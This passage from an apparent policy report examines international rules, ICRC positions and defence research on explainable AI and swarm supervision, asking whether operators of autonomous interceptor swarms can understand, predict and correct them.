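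Sari sees a further difficulty, especially for swarms, in the adopted text, which refers only to components "operating together". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which limited the system to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another confirm it and a third machine strike, with the roles changing from one engagement to the next. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. In the convoy example, the weapon might include the friendly surveillance drone whenever its camera feeds the interceptors.

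#### What the text requires of people

On 3 September the chair changed a provision on understanding. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft would ensure that the matter "can be understood". When he presented the final report the following week, he said its safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This duty concerns the weapon and is weaker than the directive's training clause, which requires operators and commanders to actually understand the system. It is also broader, because it covers effects as well as functioning.

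The report also requires human judgement and control, which Italy's delegate described as "exercised directly or indirectly". Türkiye, a NATO member, joined the consensus on the understanding that these words do not set a new legal standard or require constant direct human control in every phase of use. Those accounts do not suggest that an operator must be able to correct a swarm's beliefs in flight.

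Some of the gaps concern correction directly. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed matters that the group had left for later, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The United States also wanted more work on when and how states should review modifications. Swarm Forge's plan for learning in the field falls within this gap, since the swarm may have changed after lawyers reviewed it.

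#### What happened in November

The report is not binding, as Panama noted in September. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the review conference in November would start negotiations on a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report did not reflect all the progress made but gave negotiators a sufficient foundation.

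But the expert group had recommended that the conference decide on future work by consensus, so the willing states could not outvote the others. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. The conference ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, an outcome Ziegler (2026) called a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. An assessor can cite the September text as evidence of common ground, but not as a treaty obligation that a contractor must meet.

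### The Red Cross: predict the effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict but cannot make it, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The person deciding to launch an attack most needs to be able to do this, and needs to do it before the attack.

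The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defended a similar rule in the July draft of the UN report. That rule prohibited using these weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC regards it as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If that is right, the core of the rule already binds states, whatever happens to the UN text. The draft also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate.

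Predicting a swarm's effects is different from predicting its behaviour. It may be impossible to forecast which of the 24 interceptors will hit which attacker, because they allocate targets among themselves. The commander could still predict the effects well if every target will be an attack drone and all the wreckage will fall within a strip of empty land. Conversely, each interceptor might follow its rules exactly while the group drifts, one pursuit at a time, until the wreckage is falling on a village. An explanation of a single drone's choice would not reveal this drift, so the assessor needs evidence about the whole group.

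The ICRC also wanted two rules that the July draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. Other objects, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers, may stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. Interceptors that attack armed drones fit the second rule easily. The variant in which they go ahead to strike "enemy trucks" does not, because an army may use the same kind of truck as a farmer.

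### Judgement or control?

For a decade, governments and campaigners have argued over whether people must keep "control" of these weapons or exercise "judgement" over the use of force. The choice of word alone does little to settle what is required. In September Russia called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but insisted that states choose its forms and methods for themselves. China said in a 2022 working paper that acceptable autonomous weapons remain under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, "at any time" would require a stronger means of stopping the weapons than the directive does.

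Human Rights Watch and many states that want a treaty favour "meaningful human control", and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) used the phrase during the November conference. Their case is that making a decision is different from being able to carry it out. If the operator correctly judges that an interceptor heading for the friendly surveillance drone should turn back, but has no way to make it do so, the drone is still destroyed. It also seems unfair to hold people responsible for an outcome they had no power to change. In September, Austria added a practical reason for a common legal standard, warning that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law.

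The United States gave a good reply in its 2018 white paper. An operator could control every part of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgement. This would happen if the operator had to press a button for each interception while 40 attack drones arrived in a minute. Automation can also bring the result closer to what a person intended, as when a guided missile hits the chosen vehicle and an unguided one hits the house beside it. On this view, insisting on control could keep people busy with the machine when they should be thinking about the attack.

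Each argument is about a real failure, and neither word alone prevents both failures. The UN group eventually used both words. Its earlier drafts had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the last week. The new order matters because "human" no longer comes before "control". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United States, which had long preferred "judgment", praised the paragraphs that explain how the two ideas relate.

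The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters most to a swarm's operator after launch. Under a judgement standard, the assessor mainly examines what the operator and commander knew when they activated the interceptors. If jamming then cuts the link, their earlier judgement may still be appropriate. Under a control standard, the assessor also asks what restrains the swarm now that the link is lost. Limits that the drones enforce on themselves could be a good answer, since Britain and the ICRC both accept control through limits set beforehand.

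The words "judgement" and "control" also support different parts of a concept-level system. Requiring judgement is a reason to show the operator that an interceptor has classified an aircraft as an attacker, while requiring control is a reason to let the operator change that classification. But calling off the interception is also a form of control, so even "control", the stronger word, does not require concept correction.

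### What to add to the six checks

An assessor of an allied system can add four items. The rules in them vary in how binding they are, and not all are legal duties.

| Addition | Source | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders can predict the swarm's effects | ICRC; the UN text asks that people can understand anticipated effects | Commanders write down what the swarm will hit, and where, before each trial; testers compare this with the result |
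| Each mission has limits on area, duration and number of engagements | ICRC | Trials that run past each limit, with the radio link both working and jammed |
| The design includes a means of understanding the system | British policy | A named feature, and trials showing that operators make better decisions with it |
| Targets are military by nature | ICRC proposal, missing from the July draft of the UN text | The list of permitted targets, with the reason for each |

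The directive covers area and duration but doesn't specifically mention the number of engagements. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended that states limit the scale of use as well as its duration and area, partly so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack.

The number of engagements allowed matters because the risk of a mistake grows with each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the interceptors wrongly identify 2 per cent of the aircraft they engage, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* engagements is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18 per cent for 10 engagements and 55 per cent for 40. In a real swarm the errors would probably not be independent, because every drone runs the same model. If one interceptor misidentifies an aircraft, the next may well do the same, and a flight of similar friendly drones could produce a series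 of mistakes. A limit of 10 engagements would force the swarm to stop or ask the operator after the tenth.

The limit would also leave the convoy undefended against the eleventh attacker if the operator could not answer in time. A commander might therefore allow many engagements around the convoy, where the targets are uncrewed, and very few when the same drones go ahead to strike vehicles. If the British and American commanders choose different numbers, the swarm needs a single value before take-off, and only the lower one complies with both sets of orders.

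## What defence research on explainable AI set out to do, and what it measured

Under British policy, designers should provide a means of understanding, and under the stricter reading of the directive, the display should improve decisions. Both standards call for trials in which operators do better with an explanation than without one. Defence researchers have run such trials for about a decade, many under the Explainable AI programme (XAI) of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency. The programme began in May 2017 with a four-year schedule and has ended, but its questions and measures are still a good guide to what "explainable" can mean in a contract.

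### DARPA's programme and the question it left as extra credit

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The intended user was someone who depends on the system's output, not the engineer who built it. DARPA wanted these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the systems.

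The programme had two problem areas, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, software searches large collections of video and other material and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator directs autonomous systems through a series of missions and uses explanations from an after-action review to decide which tasks to delegate next time. In the convoy case, the operator would learn after the mission why six interceptors left the north side of the road. That would help with the second check, on understanding the system's functioning and limits, but would come too late for the decision about those six.

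Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some modified neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, an idea that concept models take further. Others used models with a more readable structure, or experimented on a finished model as a black box until they could describe its behaviour in simpler terms. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the goal as a portfolio of methods that would let future developers trade performance against explainability.

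DARPA held that no automatic score could establish whether an explanation worked, so it required each team to test its system on people. The evaluation plan had four conditions: the explainable system with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with explanations switched off, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing results with full explanations and with explanations switched off isolates the effect of the explanations. To see whether making the model explainable reduced its performance, the explainable system with explanations switched off can be compared with the conventional one.

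The teams measured whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better, and knew when to trust it. Correction had a lower priority. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of programme slides (Gunning, 2017), lists six questions for the user of an unexplainable system, the last of which is "How do I correct an error?" The same slide gives six matching answers for the user of the future explainable system, but the last, "I know why you erred", is about the cause of an error rather than how to correct it. The slides list correctability among the measures but label it "Extra Credit", and it is missing from the table of measurement categories that Gunning and Aha published two years later.

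### An agent with no reasons to give

One team found that an explanation can fail because there is nothing in the model to explain. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The network played about as well as a person and sometimes turned onto a side path at the last moment, as if to escape an enemy.

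The researchers wanted explanations of the form "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there". To get them, they changed one thing at a time and recorded what the agent did, but the resulting explanations made no sense. After much debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their method, so they ran the game with fewer enemies, or none, and with parts of the board already covered. None of these changes should have made the game harder, but the agent's scores collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had learned no general rule about enemies.

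More varied training helped. In another game, after training on 10,000 versions of the environment, one algorithm coped with 90 per cent of new versions and another with 80 per cent. But every algorithm the team tried did badly in conditions even subtly different from those it had trained in.

This matters for any display that gives a reason for a robot's behaviour. If the convoy's display shows "pursuing attacker" next to interceptor 14, an assessor can replay that moment in the simulator with the attacker removed. If the interceptor makes the same turn, the label is wrong, even if it seems plausible. The third check, on whether staff can explain and audit the system, should include such tests, because documentation of the training would not have revealed the problem with the Amidar agent.

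### Explanations after the event

The same team then tested explanations with people. Each participant defended a base in StarCraft II, a strategy game, with two groups of five marines, and could either command both groups or hand one to an AI agent. The researchers deliberately gave the agent faults that made it perform poorly in about a third of the attacks. One fault made it stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd.

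Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its recorded games. After the explanations, they were better at predicting the agent's successes and failures, and they scored higher. They chose better moments to use it, and some learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left so that the fault would not occur. Because the explanations came last, practice may account for part of the gain. However, the team found no significant evidence of improvement without the explanations.

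These conditions made the agent's faults easier to understand. An experimenter led each participant through the display and had them read explanations aloud, and the faults followed rules that could be stated in a sentence, which may not be true of a real network's faults. Even so, some people rejected correct explanations that they had understood, because no human would fail that way. Others described the agent as "scared of the big enemies". Druce and colleagues concluded that a simpler and more consistent agent may make a better teammate than a more capable one. This is relevant when a contractor offers a more powerful policy model.

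Another XAI team had less success with drones. In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) simulated drones delivering supplies to troops in the mountains and asked users which of two drones was better for a given mission. The explanations covered what each drone did, why, and where on the map the risks lay. When given after the decision, they had only a small effect on users' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. The team suggested that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when a person can still act on them.

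### The Army's three levels

The US Army Research Laboratory had been working on explanations for use during a mission. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) set out the laboratory's model of what an interface should show so that an operator can decide whether to step in. The model adapts a well-known account of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements around them, understand what these mean together, and project what will happen next. It applies these three steps to the machine.

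| Level | What the display shows | When six interceptors leave the north side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the agent is doing | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Six moving south to intercept" |
| 2. Why | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Second wave detected to the south; 18 drones are enough for the north" |
| 3. What it expects to happen | Predicted results, chance of success and uncertainty | "Likely to intercept before the road; north side thinly covered for 40 seconds" |

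Read literally, the directive's requirement for feedback on system status calls for roughly the first level. The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues thought that an operator with little time might need only the first and third, which show what the swarm proposes and how it is likely to turn out. That is plausible when the prediction is good. But if the swarm has mistaken a flock of birds for the second wave, the third level will show a highly confident prediction of a successful interception, and only the second level will show reasoning that the operator can dispute.

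The model was meant to produce calibrated trust, which means relying on the machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues said they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a clear view of an unreliable system should lower it. They also expected operators' workload to grow, since there would be more to read. In two later experiments with interfaces built on the model, transparency improved operators' performance without necessarily adding to the workload they reported, according to *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017). Trust rose with transparency, but stopped rising when the interface also displayed uncertainty.

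### A convoy, a route planner and six bad suggestions

The laboratory's most useful experiments for an assessor involve a convoy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each participant supervised three simulated vehicles moving through a city: their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. Participants also watched for threats and answered questions from headquarters. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested changing route whenever there might be danger ahead, and the participant accepted or rejected each suggestion.

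Sixty people, mostly in their late teens and twenties, completed the first experiment. The researchers split them into three groups. One group received only RoboLeader's recommendation, another also received the reason for it, and the last received the reason along with the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six. Everyone trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a test, then ran three missions of about half an hour each. (Three others had fallen asleep during their sessions, which is some evidence of what supervising a competent machine is like.)

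RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each participant, 12 right and six wrong, so someone who accepted every one without thinking would have been correct 67 per cent of the time. Because overall accuracy can hide complete inattention, the researchers separately counted the wrong suggestions people accepted, as a measure of complacency, and timed each decision to help distinguish a careless acceptance from an honest mistake. The problem gets worse as the machine improves. If the interceptors misidentify 2 per cent of aircraft, an operator who accepts every identification without looking at the screen will be right 98 per cent of the time.

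In the first experiment, participants were less complacent when the agent gave its reason. Adding the age of the information reversed some of this benefit. It is hard to know how to use a six-hour-old report of an ambush, and participants who had this extra detail performed worse and trusted the agent less appropriately. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The ambiguous detail about age again appeared to do harm, as participants who had it performed worse and decided faster.

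Wright and colleagues thought that more information about the surroundings might offset some of the harm from badly chosen explanations. This suggests that a clear camera picture of the approaching aircraft could help the convoy's operator as much as the interceptor's account of it. It also suggests testing each item on a display separately, because a well-meant detail, such as a confidence figure of 71 per cent beside an aircraft, may leave the operator less inclined to check anything.

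### "Why this plan and not that one?"

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. The operator wants to know why interceptor 14 went south instead of staying put, and a full account of the swarm's calculations would not help. Researchers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation, and the alternative a foil.

One approach treats the gap between the robot's plan and the person's expectation as a difference between two models of the world. Let *R* be the robot's model, *H* the person's version of it, and *C*(π, *M*) the cost of a plan π under model *M*. The robot chooses the plan π with the lowest cost in *R*, which looks strange to the person if another plan has a lower cost in *H*. An explanation is a set of updates to *H* that makes π the lowest-cost plan there too, and the best explanation is the smallest such set. For example, a robot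 that takes a long way round a collapsed building may only need to report that one corridor is blocked.

People seem to explain things in a similar way. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), volunteers took the robot's part and marked up a teammate's outdated map to justify a route. The twelve who were not told to be brief tended to mark every difference between the maps. Most of the ten who were told to use as little information as possible marked only the differences needed to justify the route, which is the kind of short explanation an operator with 24 interceptors would need.

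The method assumes that the robot's model is correct. This is sensible when the robot is inside the building and the supervisor has last year's map, but dangerous when the interceptor has misclassified the friendly surveillance drone as an attacker and the operator correctly believes it is friendly. The smallest update to the operator's model that explains the interceptor's behaviour is that the drone is an attacker, so an operator who accepts the update adopts the interceptor's error.

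A more recent study, *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024), had Army funding and allowed for the possibility that the system is wrong. Participants received plans for four rescue vehicles with seven tasks, such as clearing debris and carrying casualties. The planner worked from tables listing each vehicle's speed and equipment and the requirements of each task. In four of the six scenarios, the researchers had put five errors into these tables, so the planner had produced a poor plan. Participants judged whether the plan was sound. If they suspected an error, they could ask why a vehicle did not have a particular task, and then change values in the tables one at a time.

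To answer, the software gave the task to the vehicle the participant had named, worked out a new schedule and new routes, and compared the result with the original plan. It reported only the larger differences, in words. In one case, it reported that using a dump truck instead of an ambulance would lengthen the mission from about 46 minutes to 63, and gave the speeds behind that estimate as 4 metres per second for the truck and 40 for the ambulance. The ambulance's true speed was 8 metres per second. The explanation exposed the error because it faithfully described the planner's reasoning.

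Half of the 22 participants used this system, and the other half used an earlier one that showed its comparisons in tables and sometimes returned only a message that the alternative could not run.

| Measure | Newer explanations | Earlier explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary changes, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Correct judgements of the first plan, before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
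| Correct judgements of the final plan | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The gain in errors corrected is large for such a small study, but it came from errors about equipment and task requirements. The two groups did not differ significantly on errors of speed. Both groups had explanations, so the result shows that one kind of explanation is better than another but does not show how much either helps compared with none.

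The last row is more worrying, because both groups did far worse than chance (about 50%) at judging whether the final plan was free of errors. With the newer explanations, three-quarters of the scenarios still ended with at least one error in the tables. Participants had found and fixed real mistakes, and this apparently left them sure that they had fixed everything. Schneider and colleagues noted that neither method was designed to show whether the whole plan was right. An assessor who tests correction should therefore ask operators, once they have finished, whether anything is still wrong.

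### More confidence, worse decisions

Outside defence, several studies have found that explanations raise confidence more reliably than they improve judgement. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test in which people matched academic papers to suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw passages highlighted by popular explanation methods found the highlighting helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Heather Wright, September 2026) reports on research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Evaluators could make worse decisions when an AI system gave its reasoning than when it gave only a recommendation.

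Some people may not read the explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) was planned as a study of how the presentation of explanations affects trust, but its data showed that participants did not read every explanation in detail, as the study had assumed they would. Baer and colleagues (2026) suggest that users may not notice small inaccuracies in an explanation, or may still learn useful rules from it until the inaccuracies pass some threshold. If so, a slightly faulty display could still be useful on average. But the operator of an armed swarm has to notice the particular occasion when it is wrong, and an average would hide a failure to do so. *Don't Be Fooled*, by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, points out that few studies have examined how incorrect explanations affect the people who rely on them.

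The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes Australian defence-funded experiments in which people allocated resources with the help of an AI planner. They did better and trusted the planner more when they were given explanations than when they were not.

Whether an explanation helped may have depended on whether the user had anything to check it against. The rescue planner's account contained a speed that anyone familiar with the ambulance would know was wrong. RoboLeader's reasons concerned dangers that also appeared on the participant's map. A highlighted passage or a fluent paragraph is harder to check, and may mainly make the recommendation sound carefully considered. This is a hypothesis, because none of these studies was designed to compare the two kinds of explanation. But it suggests that "attacker, 300 metres, closing" would be more useful on the convoy's display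 than a well-written justification, because the operator can check it against the camera picture.

### Trust, teamwork or correction

These projects justified explanation in three ways, so a contractor who cites one of them may be offering evidence for the wrong thing. Higher trust is the weakest evidence, because a display could also make operators trust a bad swarm. The Army's idea of calibrated trust is much better, but testers can only measure it if the trial includes cases where the swarm is wrong.

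Team performance is closer to what the directive requires. The StarCraft players improved because they learned when to use the agent and how to avoid its faults. Of the four kinds of correction, this was redirection. The agent still had the faults, and a player who forgot about the bottom left of the map would have encountered them again.

Only the rescue study gave people a wrong value, let them replace it, and counted the results. This is close to concept correction, but an important difference is that participants corrected a planner's tables at their own pace before a mission, not a robot's identification of aircraft during one. Any trial of a swarm should count unnecessary changes, as this study did. Suppose the interceptors are tracking 40 aircraft and have misidentified one. If an operator corrects that label but also changes a right label to a wrong one, the swarm still has one aircraft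 misidentified. If that aircraft is an attacker now marked "friendly", the interceptors will let it through to the trucks.

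## How swarm programmes let one person direct many robots

The volunteers who corrected the rescue planner's tables had only four vehicles to consider and could work at their own pace, whereas a swarm operator has to keep up with dozens of robots as they move. Engineers have mostly dealt with this by giving the operator fewer decisions to make. Two DARPA programmes, which held their last events in 2021, tried this with real robots. One sent swarms into mock towns, and the other sent smaller teams to search tunnels and caves.

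### Calling plays in a mock town

The OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to put swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots into built-up areas. One team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor all 250, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). For the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the team had 183 robots (44 ground robots and 139 small drones). It added simulated vehicles, which the operator commanded in the same way as the real ones.

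OFFSET's "swarm commander" did an operator's job, running the swarm during the mission. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the operator's interface in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The operator wore a virtual-reality headset and used hand controllers to turn, move and enlarge a three-dimensional model of the town. Pointing at a robot brought up its type, payload, battery level, radio contact, current task and planned route. Rings around known hazards showed each hazard's range. Side panels listed the tasks under way and the hazards found, and a synthetic voice announced failures, such as "Surveil failed".

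Nearly all of this information falls under the first of the Army's three levels of transparency, which covers what the machine is doing. The operator can also learn a little about what comes next from a planned route. But nothing in the description gave a robot's reasons, and an operator who sees "Surveil failed" has to work out why.

The operator gave orders mainly by choosing pre-set tactics. In its slides on the programme, DARPA compared the mission to a game and the tactics to plays, with simpler behaviours and skills underneath. If an operator ordered the swarm to survey a building, for example, a central program called the dispatcher picked nearby robots with suitable cameras and turned the order into instructions for each one. The operator could name particular robots instead, but this took longer. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the operator to a quarterback,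 who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

The team did much of the work before the mission, writing a plan in several phases and refining it in a simulator. The operator then released each phase by pressing a virtual button. On 16 November, a plan of only eight tactics was meant to launch all 91 real robots at once.

When something went wrong, the operator could stop a robot, end a tactic, call robots back to the launch area or give them a new task. The operator could also "nudge" robots that were blocking one another. A nudged drone climbed a set distance and then planned a new route. Among the four kinds of correction, all these commands count as stopping or redirecting.

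The exercise gave operators little reason to correct a robot's classifications. DARPA represented fighters, civilians and explosives with printed square markers that cameras read easily, and a look-up table supplied each marker's meaning. A robot could miss a marker, but it did not have to work out whether a person was a fighter or a civilian. The convoy's interceptors have to make that kind of classification whenever they determine whether an aircraft is an attacker. OFFSET is therefore good evidence that one person can move many robots around a town, but weak evidence that one person can catch the robots' classification errors.

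### When the operator was overloaded

Adams and colleagues measured how hard two operators worked over 12 shifts at the final exercise. Each operator wore a chest sensor for heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone to record speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these readings into a workload score out of 100, and scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached that level. The researchers answered "Yes!" to the question in their title.

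An assessor can learn more from when overload occurred than from the average. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes. Operators usually waited for blocked robots to free themselves, but this operator stepped in early to keep the swarm moving. About 16 per cent of the scores from that period showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent after the visitors left. Nerves may explain some of the difference, because stress also raises heart rate and breathing. Later that morning, the operator was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out how many robots were active, out of action or in need of new batteries. A better status display might have shortened the overload.

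Equipment failures caused the longest overload, which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on the following day. The network had been failing, the software had crashed, and the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, less than a third of the previous day's number, to keep going.

One operator described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the dispatcher to choose robots and had to pick them individually. The dispatcher might have launched real drones near the safety crew when only simulated ones were safe to use. Pre-set tactics reduce the operator's work only if he can leave that choice to the software. If the convoy's operator stops trusting the interceptors to divide up targets, he may have to give up to 24 separate orders instead of one for the whole swarm.

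These results probably make the system look better than it is. Both operators had helped develop it and had been with the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload, which was probably a large part of the total. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger, ran the dispatcher and relayed instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, including a swarm commander who planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. A claim that one person can direct 100 robots may therefore be true of the person sending the orders but leave out most of the crew.

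Workload also says little about judgement. An operator who fails to notice that six interceptors are chasing birds will have a low score.

### Sixteen searches, with and without an operator

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, robot teams searched unfamiliar tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Only one person could direct each team's robots. A team scored a point for each object if it reported the right type and a location within five metres of the object's actual position.

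Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions with the system that took second place. They began with recordings of four hour-long cave runs, in which the operator drove robots by hand less than 4 per cent of the time, mainly to send them to new areas. This was so little that they wondered whether the robots needed an operator at all.

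Researchers held 12 half-hour runs at a test site in Brisbane with three or four ground robots. In six runs, the operator, one of two experts, could step in at any time. In the other six, the operator could only confirm or reject what the robots reported finding.

| Measure | Operator could step in | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
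| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

Operators who could step in mostly used a middle setting, in which the robots planned their own actions but the operator could assign a task or mark an area as a priority. They drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. They stepped in to save time, to send robots to promising areas they were neglecting, and to get robots through narrow gaps or over rough ground.

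Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of runs, in which an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. In that pair, the robots alone found seven objects, while the team with an operator found 14. In at least two other pairs, the scores were equal. So the operator occasionally helped a lot and made little difference the rest of the time. An average over many missions would hide this. The difference in emergency stops is too small to mean much.

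Operators rated the missions in which they stepped in as more demanding, and they took longer to attend to reports from the robots. Part of the delay may come from the design of the experiment, because each operator did the run with control first and then watched the robots on the same course, when he already knew where many of the objects were. The researchers also note that operators were not trying to minimise this delay. One operator recalled that taking over from the robots in an earlier cave run had made them roll over and damaged them. The other wondered whether a bad mood had made him intervene more.

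The study included something close to concept correction. Operators with full control could fix an object's reported position before submitting it. The rules of the other runs forbade this, even when the pictures showed the mistake. One operator thought he had gained at least one point by making such a fix. But the fix changed only the report sent to the judges, whereas concept correction would also change what the robot did next.

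After watching the robots work alone, the operators trusted them more and expected to intervene less. They also said they could not always understand the robots' behaviour, even in missions that went well. One wrongly expected the robots to run out of time on the paths they chose. The robots' good record is a reasonable basis for trust when the task is finding backpacks, but it would not satisfy a rule that operators understand the system. It also gives an operator little warning that conditions have changed and the record no longer applies.

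### Turning robot status into task cards

Another team in the challenge, led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, redesigned its display around the operator's next job. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that each robot had more than 30 sensors and status readings for the operator to follow. The new display combined these into one card per robot, showing its overall condition and a colour. Beside it were cards for that robot's tasks, and a three-dimensional map filled the rest of the screen.

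A program called Copilot created the tasks, worked out their order and carried out those it could. If a task failed, Copilot tried again several times before involving the operator. Some steps, such as sending a robot into a cave, always required a person's approval. A robot's card flashed red when the robot had fallen over, was low on battery or needed help, and one click took the operator to that robot on the map. This addresses a complaint from one of the operators in Brisbane, who had no way to know that a robot's motor had failed until he happened to check on it.

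The team once sent six robots into the course in five and a half minutes. With the earlier system, sending in a single robot had taken longer than that. The improvement can't be attributed to the cards alone, because the team had also automated many of the steps and gained experience.

The team's change to how the operator checked finds is more relevant to correction. It cut the time to review one possible object from about 90 seconds to 15. The team could then let the robots report less certain finds, because the operator could check nearly six times as many reports in the same total time. The same trade-off applies to the convoy's interceptors. If the operator can check each aircraft quickly, the software can refer more doubtful cases to them.

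The cards also did not show each robot's estimate of how dangerous the ground around it was, so during the final run the operator went back for a while to an older engineering display. Kaufmann and colleagues call this information valuable when robots do something unexpected. A red card would direct the convoy's operator to interceptor 14, but the operator would still need to see what interceptor 14 had misclassified as an attacker.

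### What current US programmes ask of the operator

The Pentagon has since moved from experiments to buying in quantity. Replicator, announced in 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group succeeded it, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy added Swarm Forge. The strongest public statement about operators from any of these efforts is General Donovan's remark that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. However, he was describing an aim, not a requirement that a programme could fail to meet. Swarm Forge's request to industry for "minimal operator intervention" partly conflicts with that aim.

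The Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (29 June 2026) put most of this work under one official. This manager directs the development and purchase of most unmanned systems, including swarming software, although the largest existing programmes are exempt. The manager also oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and operational testing, sets safety certification standards and, as far as the law allows, can halt the fielding of any system.

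An official with those powers could make every swarm programme test whether operators understand the swarm and can correct it. The memo does not require such tests, and it sets no standard for what operators must understand, does not mention explanations and does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. The manager must report regularly on production and test results, and other parts of the department are told that "Speed of execution is paramount".

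The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a four-star officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the first commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

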